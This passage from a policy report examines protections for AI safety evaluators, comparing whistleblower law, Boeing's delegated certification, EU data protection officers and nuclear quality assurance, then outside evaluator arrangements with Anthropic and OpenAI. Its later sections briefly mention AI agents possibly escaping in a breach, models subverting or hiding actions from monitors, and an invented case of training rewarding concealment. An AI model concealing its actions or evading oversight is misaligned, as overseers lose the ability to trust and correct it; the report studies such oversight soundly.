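An evaluator who goes to the press has much less protection. SB 53 does not expressly cover public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. A journalist can promise not to name her, but her employer may still search for the source. If it finds her, it can accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement.

Insiders seem to respond to this risk by staying anonymous. AIWI has documented six people at AI developers who raised concerns under their own names and 16 cases in which insiders did so anonymously. These are only the cases the group could find.

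The table gives the position of a covered employee in California at each step.

| Whom she tells | Who learns her name | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager and anyone he tells | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
| Internal hotline | Nobody, unless she gives her name or the details identify her | The same, if the report goes to someone with authority over her or to a covered employee who can investigate |
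| Director | The director, unless the report comes through the anonymous channel | Probably the same |
| Attorney General or federal authority | Possibly the officials who handle the report | The same |
| Journalist | The journalist, and the employer if it traces the leak | None expressly |

### An evaluator whose test was cut short

Suppose the evaluator in the example works in California and thinks her company cut the uplift trial short to meet the launch date. Nobody broke a rule, because the safety framework does not specify how many volunteers a trial needs.

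She is a covered employee under SB 53, which lists help with a biological or chemical weapon among the dangers. The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, but she mainly believes that nobody knows whether there is one. When her manager cuts the trial to 40 volunteers, she has no results and almost no claim to protection. Three weeks later, the near-doubling of the success rate gives her a stronger claim, though the company could reply that the increase was not statistically significant. She would also have to explain how success at one laboratory procedure could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

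An evaluator may use the anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present such a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished her.

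She would be much safer from retaliation if the developer's framework had specified a trial with 200 volunteers. SB 53 forbids a developer from breaking its own framework, so any employee who reported that the trial used only 40 would be protected. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore has more freedom over its tests, and its staff can safely report less.

Her position may also improve once the company publishes the system card. If the card mentions only that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, she could reasonably believe this is a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk and report it as a violation. The company would answer that the sentence is true. But customers would already be using the model by then, so the law may protect her better after the launch than before it, when her warning could have delayed the release.

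A law could avoid these difficulties by protecting the evaluator's job itself, whatever she reports, as some laws do for checkers in other fields.

### European law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders. It has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. In late 2025 the EU launched a secure online tool for reporting such breaches.

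An evaluator who thinks nobody broke a rule may still have a breach of law to report under the directive, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. She could argue that a trial with 40 volunteers fell short of that standard even though the company's own framework allowed it. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly breaking it, and she might argue that running a test too small to detect what it was meant to detect does this. The company would dispute both arguments, but she would not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

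European law can also protect people who go to the press. OpenAI tells its EU staff that this protection may apply if they reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if they reasonably fear that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is fairly close to what the Right to Warn letter asked for. But the protection comes from the national laws of EU countries, so an evaluator employed in San Francisco could not rely on it to keep her job.

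### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI developers. Separate laws protect private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in protection with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might escape and warned the government. SB 53 might not have helped her much either, because she would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

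In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold for deaths or damage. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover contractors and former employees, who would need only to act in good faith. The hypothetical evaluator would no longer have to show that the procedure could harm more than 50 people, but she would still have to argue that a model nobody has tested properly is a specific danger.

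The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by early December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

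In October, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a narrower bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission polices deceptive business claims, so the bill might help an evaluator who thinks a system card misleads customers.

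Developers have not consistently supported such laws. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable when a law protects disclosure to the press, but less so when it protects only reports to managers and government officials.

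### What happens to people who report

Even with good legal protection, reporting can end a career. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

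That figure probably overstates the risk for an evaluator who raises a concern with her manager. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem quietly, and it relies on the employees' own accounts of why they suffered. The figure is still a fair warning to anyone considering exposing serious wrongdoing under her own name, especially since some legal protections already existed during those years.

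Financial rewards seem to lead more employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud is often committed against the government, and US law gives people who expose such fraud a share of the money the government recovers. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

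Reducing the financial loss from being dismissed may also make employees more willing to report problems. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when US states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce that loss, employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator. States changed their benefits at different times, so the study could compare similar workplaces under more and less generous rules. This makes it less likely that something else caused the increase.

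Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would do little for an evaluator who would lose $1.5 million in unvested shares. Letting those shares vest on dismissal would help her far more. If the company accused her of misconduct to withhold them, an independent investigator could rule on the accusation. SB 53 requires neither vesting on dismissal nor an independent investigator, so an evaluator dismissed today may have to persuade a court to restore her shares.

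## In-house checkers whose independence the law protects

Whistleblower laws help an evaluator mainly after she has raised a concern, and only if her report meets the legal requirements. In some fields, the law protects the checker's role itself. Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on behalf of the US government. Many companies in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer and may not punish that officer for doing the job. US nuclear plants must keep their quality assurance staff free from pressure over budgets and deadlines. Like in-house evaluators, these people are usually paid by the company they check.

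### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

An airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to qualified people in the industry. Under its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a whole company to do this work. Manufacturers may then approve design changes in their own products, as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains.

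At Boeing, a group of employees called the ODA unit does this work. Its members inspect aircraft, witness tests and decide whether designs comply with the FAA's rules. While a member does this work, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. The rest of the time she is an ordinary salaried Boeing employee.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, gives the fullest account of how this worked in practice. Before the FAA introduced the ODA programme in 2005, it appointed individual engineers itself, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing appointed the unit members with little FAA involvement, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the FAA's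 specialists, which spared the specialists many enquiries. But an engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, and that the new system lacked this check.

By 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while the ODA unit had about 1,500 members, more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

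The FAA also delegated more of the work as the 737 MAX project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The programme was meant to delegate routine, low-risk designs and leave anything new or critical to safety with the FAA.

Delegation still has a respectable record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and regulators in other countries also delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. The House committee thinks this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Fatal crashes are so rare that certification could get worse for years before the decline was visible in the accident figures.

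### Boeing's survey of its own checkers

In November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification, Boeing surveyed the unit's members, and more than 520 took part. Of those who answered, 39% said they had encountered what they saw as potential undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and the strain of working for the FAA while also serving as Boeing's experts.

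A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress. When members of the House committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39%, he pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But an employee can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

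Only about a third of the unit seems to have answered the survey, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely because they were afraid. About 200 respondents reported pressure, which is roughly 14% of the 1,500 people in the unit even if nobody else had felt any.

### What the unit knew about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

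Members of the ODA unit knew of warning signs that the FAA had not heard about, but they did not pass them on, and no specific rule required them to. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had found the result "catastrophic". In 2016 one member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and concluded that the design broke no real requirement. Another member asked how false sensor data would affect MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the concern.

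The House committee also cites a 2013 email about how to describe MCAS. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they proposed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A unit member approved the proposal. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same email limited the name to internal use.

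Nobody appears to have threatened a unit member in any of these cases. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and the members interpreted their duty to inform the FAA narrowly. A ban on threats would therefore have made little difference, but a duty to report unresolved safety concerns to the FAA might have revealed the problem before the first crash. An AI evaluator who raises a worrying result only with her colleagues likewise depends on them not to explain it away.

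The FAA was a poor safeguard. It first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and made it more powerful, it did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. That office found out only after the first crash. In two other safety disputes, over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. So a regulator can be captured too, and its managers may side with the company against a checker who reports to it.

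One party's staff wrote the report, but it relies mainly on Boeing's emails and on interviews with the people involved. An international group of aviation authorities had also found signs of undue pressure on unit members and doubted that the FAA office had enough engineers.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still selects unit members, but the FAA must approve each one chosen since January 2022. The FAA has 30 days to decide, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*, and cannot delegate the approval to the company, according to the text of the law on Justia. The provision that comes closest to fixing what went wrong with the 737 MAX requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can control the aircraft without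 a pilot's command.

Another provision makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work. According to PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*, the FAA can fine the supervisor for each violation, and unit members must report interference promptly. Interference includes "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as harassment or threats, as well as giving the member other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA (FindLaw, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*).

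Less obvious forms of retaliation may fall outside this definition. Suppose a unit member who earns $120,000 refuses to approve a part, and her supervisor later gives her a 2% pay rise instead of the 4% she would have had. (These numbers are invented.) She loses $2,400 in the first year. Even if she gets 4% every year after that, her losses will total about $29,000 over ten years, because each later rise builds on a smaller salary. The supervisor has not threatened anyone, and he can say that her other work was average.

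Boeing also separated the managers of its ODA unit from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members in 2022.

### Whether the reform worked

The 2020 act also called for an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still punish unit members through their salaries and furlough ranking, the order in which it lays people off. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

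Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so for them the new reporting line existed only "on paper". The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. FAA staff described FAA managers making agreements with Boeing that overruled the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. The House committee had described a similar problem four years earlier.

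Interviews can show that these things happened but not how often. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its measures had worked, which could have helped show how often, but Boeing provided none. The panel concluded that the company was not monitoring those measures.

The FAA's panel also found that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers, and recommended that staff stop doing so. The House committee had wanted unit members to talk to the FAA more. Both can be right, because a checker should be free to take a safety concern to the regulator, but her colleagues will stop telling her things if the regulator treats her as a general informant. Tomek Korbak had a similar problem at OpenAI, where he had to decide how much to tell METR.

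The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including the 44 addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Later enforcement showed that the pressure continued. The FAA (2025) announced on 12 September that it had proposed $3,139,319 in fines for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, an employee outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had found that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards.

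The FAA proposed to fine Boeing the most the law allowed, an amount that also covered hundreds of quality-control failures. At its 2018 rate of gross profit, nearly $20 billion a year, Boeing would earn that amount back in about an hour and a half. The FAA mentioned no penalty for the employee. The ban on interference applies only to supervisors, so it may not cover a colleague who pressures a checker to meet a deadline.

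The incident closely resembles some from before the reform. The FAA had proposed $1.25 million in penalties, partly because managers outside the unit had allegedly put undue pressure on its members in 2018 and 2019. Some employees in the unit had also reported to managers the FAA had not approved to supervise them. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure that unit members were "adequately independent", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

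The 2025 fines also covered an accident in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reported that accident investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits. Because the failure happened in the factory, it is little evidence of whether unit members can now resist pressure. But it suggests that the FAA's own checks were still weak three years after the reform.

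This evidence suggests the reform helped, but it left Boeing in control of unit members' pay and careers. Known cases of pressure are hard to interpret, because better reporting would reveal more of them even if pressure had become rarer. Repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions would be a better test. If about 520 people answered again, a fall of at least six percentage points from 39% would be unlikely to be due to chance. Somebody other than Boeing should run the survey, since unit members who fear retaliation may not answer their employer frankly.

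### Data protection officers in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor.

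Under Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may not instruct its data protection officer on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. It must give her the resources she needs, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. But she can only advise, so the company can go ahead with a new use of customers' data even if she objects.

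The EU's Court of Justice considered the limits of the protection against dismissal in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after the appointment, because it was restructuring and planned to outsource the work. German law goes further than the EU rule and allows a company to dismiss such an employee only for a serious reason. The lower German courts held that the restructuring was not a serious reason. Leistritz argued that German law could not add this requirement to the EU rule.

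The court ruled that Germany could give officers extra protection, as long as this did not undermine the regulation's aims, for example by keeping an unqualified officer in post. It read the EU rule itself as a ban on dismissing officers for reasons connected with their tasks. Under that rule alone, a company that wants to get rid of a troublesome officer has an incentive to find another reason, such as a restructuring, and the dispute is then about the company's motive. Under the German rule, even a genuine restructuring would not justify the dismissal.

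If a rule like the EU's protected AI evaluators, OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 would be arguing about the company's motive. A rule like Germany's would instead require OpenAI to show that the researchers had committed a serious breach. The company could probably still dismiss them if they had leaked secrets.

In 2023 the same court ruled that a data protection officer may not hold another post in which she decides why and how her employer processes personal data. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an evaluator from testing filters she helped design.

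In 2023, 25 data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings such authorities together, published the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), the EDPB considered the results encouraging because most officers said they had the necessary skills and could act independently. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that resources and training may not be keeping up with the growing complexity of the job.

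The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Of the 17,490 responses, 15,108 came from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. An organisation that reported giving its officer instructions would be admitting to its regulator that it had broken the law. The officers' answers are more informative, but the officers were also answering an official questionnaire about their own employers. Boeing's survey included direct questions about pressure, and the answers were much less reassuring.

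### Quality assurance at nuclear plants

Anyone who builds or runs a nuclear power plant in the United States must have a quality assurance programme, whose staff check that others have done safety-related work properly. The rule, Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, dates from 1970. Quality staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

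This is almost exactly the AI evaluator's problem. If the rule applied to her, she could argue that her company had broken it by cutting her trial to meet a launch date. But the rule lets the company decide what level is high enough. The company also appoints, pays and can dismiss the quality staff, although a separate rule forbids it to retaliate against them for raising safety concerns.

The rule failed badly at the Zimmer plant in Ohio. Cincinnati Gas & Electric, one of the owners, left much of the quality assurance to Kaiser, the contractor building the plant, so Kaiser's inspectors were checking their own employer's work. In 1981 the commission proposed a $200,000 fine after finding that the programme was inadequate, quality records were false and people at the site had harassed inspectors. In November 1982 it halted safety-related construction. The owners gave up on nuclear power at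 the nearly finished plant in 1984 and converted it to burn coal.

The rule had been in force for more than a decade by then, so inspectors at Zimmer had a legal right to independence even while co-workers were harassing them. The system worked in the sense that the plant never ran as a nuclear station, but the regulator had to stop construction, and it did so only after most of the money had been spent. If a regulator found a similar failure at an AI developer after release, it might be too late to prevent the harm.

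### What the EU asks of AI developers

No AI rule gives in-house evaluators a position like any of these. The closest is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show they meet the AI Act's duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

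Under the safety chapter, developers should divide responsibility for these risks among people who manage them and people who oversee, monitor and check that work. For example, a board committee might oversee it while the head of internal audit checks it. Developers must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and give their evaluators adequate time and access to the model.

The code is vaguer about independence. It calls for developers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one. For example, staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to do so without bias, and the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. But the code does not specify who should set evaluators' pay, and it does not require outside approval to appoint or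 dismiss them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but it does not specify how independent their evaluators must be either.

| | Boeing unit member | Data protection officer | Nuclear quality staff | AI evaluator under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints her? | Boeing, with FAA approval since 2022 | The organisation | The plant's owner or contractor | The developer |
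| Who can dismiss her? | Boeing; the FAA can also end her authority to act for it | The organisation, but not for doing her tasks; some countries also require a serious reason | Her employer, but not for raising safety concerns | The developer, subject to its promise not to retaliate |
| Can she stop work? | She can refuse approval, but FAA managers have overruled members | No | The rule does not say so, but plants often give quality staff this power | No |
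| Is she personally liable? | She can lose her authority; supervisors who interfere can be fined | Not for the organisation's breaches | For deliberate misconduct | The code sets no personal penalty |
| Does a regulator re-check her work? | Yes, though the FAA has few staff for it | Regulators can investigate the organisation but do not routinely repeat her work | Yes, through inspections | The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but need not do so routinely |

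The invented evaluator's position would depend on the system. As a unit member, she could refuse to accept a trial with 40 volunteers as grounds for approving the model. As a data protection officer, she could tell the chief executive that the trial was too small. The company could still launch the model, but it could not punish her for saying so. A nuclear inspector could cite the company for setting the trial's size to fit the schedule. Under the EU code, she could point to the developer's promise of adequate time and resources, but she would depend on the Commission to ask about it.

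Giving AI evaluators the power of a Boeing unit member would be the strongest of these reforms, but also the hardest to copy, because a unit member checks an aircraft against detailed rules that the FAA wrote and Boeing cannot change. An AI evaluator mostly applies a safety framework her employer wrote, and there is no agreement on how many volunteers an uplift trial needs. Without an outside standard, her refusal to sign would be one expert's opinion against the company's, and the regulator would need its own experts to decide between them.

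The bans on instructing and punishing data protection officers would be easier to adopt for safety evaluators, because they do not depend on agreement about what counts as a safe model. A developer could write both bans into its evaluators' contracts without waiting for a law. It could also adopt the stricter German rule on dismissal and let an independent arbitrator decide whether its reason for dismissing an evaluator was serious enough.

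## External evaluators: access, funding and publication terms

A developer usually decides how much an external evaluator sees, how long she has and what she may publish, even though it does not set her salary and cannot dismiss her. She may use the same product as any customer or work in the company's offices. The table lists the main forms of access, from the most limited to the most extensive.

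| Form of access | What the outsider sees | Who can end it | What she may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What the released model shows any user | The developer can close an account, but others can open one | Whatever she finds |
| Testing before release | An early version, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The developer | What the developer approves, under OpenAI's 2025 terms |
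| Review of a risk report | The full report, some internal documents, answers from staff | The developer | Her own assessment, without confidential details |
| Embedded work | Some or nearly all internal systems, and the people who run them | The developer | Her own conclusions, after redactions |
| Government evaluators inside the company (proposed) | What the law entitles them to see | Congress | What the law allows |

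### Testing a model from outside

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which METR produced without the developer's involvement. All three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so the developers could not have stopped the work.

An outside evaluator who tests a released model has no launch date to meet, so she could spend eight weeks running the hypothetical uplift trial with 200 volunteers. But customers would already have the model. Its filters would also block many of the volunteers' requests, and she might learn more about the filters than about what the model can do without them.

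Testing before release avoids some of these problems. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions, including some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also made the terms of the agreement and any findings from unreleased models OpenAI's confidential information, so testers could not freely tell readers what they were barred from publishing.

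OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but people can disagree about what is accurate. If a tester wrote that the model nearly doubled volunteers' success rate in a 40-person trial, the company could object that the trial was too small to show this, and the tester would need its approval for any new wording.

The contract treated a model as unreleased if the public did not have it on the date a tester planned to publish her findings. So a tester whose findings persuaded OpenAI to cancel a model would still need permission to publish them.

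OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive for bias, but the advisers paid to value a company for one side were biased even when their fee was flat.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks that testing the finished model comes too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider cannot check those by asking the model questions.

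### Reviewing a developer's risk report

An outsider who reviews a risk report gets more information about the company but less access to the model. When METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic in October 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that the company had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

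A reviewer can catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support, but she starts from a document the company wrote. If the company reports only that a trial found no significant uplift, she has to think to ask how many volunteers the evaluator wanted, and then trust the answer. The company also normally chooses the reviewer, so it could pick a lenient one. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

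### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company began with METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says they can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It cannot veto their reports, Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

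Even a narrow right to redact can remove much of the evidence from a published evaluation. From August to October, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

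That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that thinks the field is moving too fast. The redactions covered only one kind of information, but most of METR's best evidence was of that kind. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had used its right, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

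Readers of such a report have to rely on METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, explained why this is a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules and report that they pass. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, other researchers need to see it.

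Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic told Reuters it keeps the right to review and sign off reports by firms new to this work while they learn how its models work. Anthropic also pays Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, and conceded when it announced the arrangement that this is not how it should work. A new evaluator on these terms depends on the developer for both its fee and its permission to publish.

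In talks with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI sought more control over publication than their public promises suggested. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without company editing. But two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once.

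Their fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator limited to one developer at a time would find it much harder to stop working with that developer, and could not compare it with its rivals.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more limited agreements with four organisations.

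Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar misbehaviour. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can tell readers what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

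OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that it uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. Apollo worries most about these models because they can do damage before customers or regulators know they exist. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI directors who can halt a release. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, a form of appeal that Timnit Gebru did not have at Google.

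METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator hoping for such an offer would have an obvious reason to please its client.

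These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he hopes they will lead to deeper access. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the two sides have not settled the details.

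### What Apollo may publish about OpenAI

Apollo's agreement shows how such terms might work in practice. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims about whether models subvert the controls that are meant to keep them in check:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
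- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Apollo finds a model earned a higher score by hiding its actions in 300 of 10,000 training episodes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out both numbers and the nature of the task because they reveal how it trains its models. Apollo could still report that training sometimes rewarded concealment, and say that it had to omit how often this happened. Readers would know about the problem, but not whether it occurred in 3% of episodes or one in a million.

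Under a second rule, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks to save computing power. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report it. If the records do not show the reason, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's explanation before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

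The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may have misunderstood the reason, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked and may be able to work out who. OpenAI's staff know that Tomek Korbak lost his job after acting as METR's contact. Some of them will tell Apollo less as a result, without Apollo knowing what they left out.

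### How independent METR is

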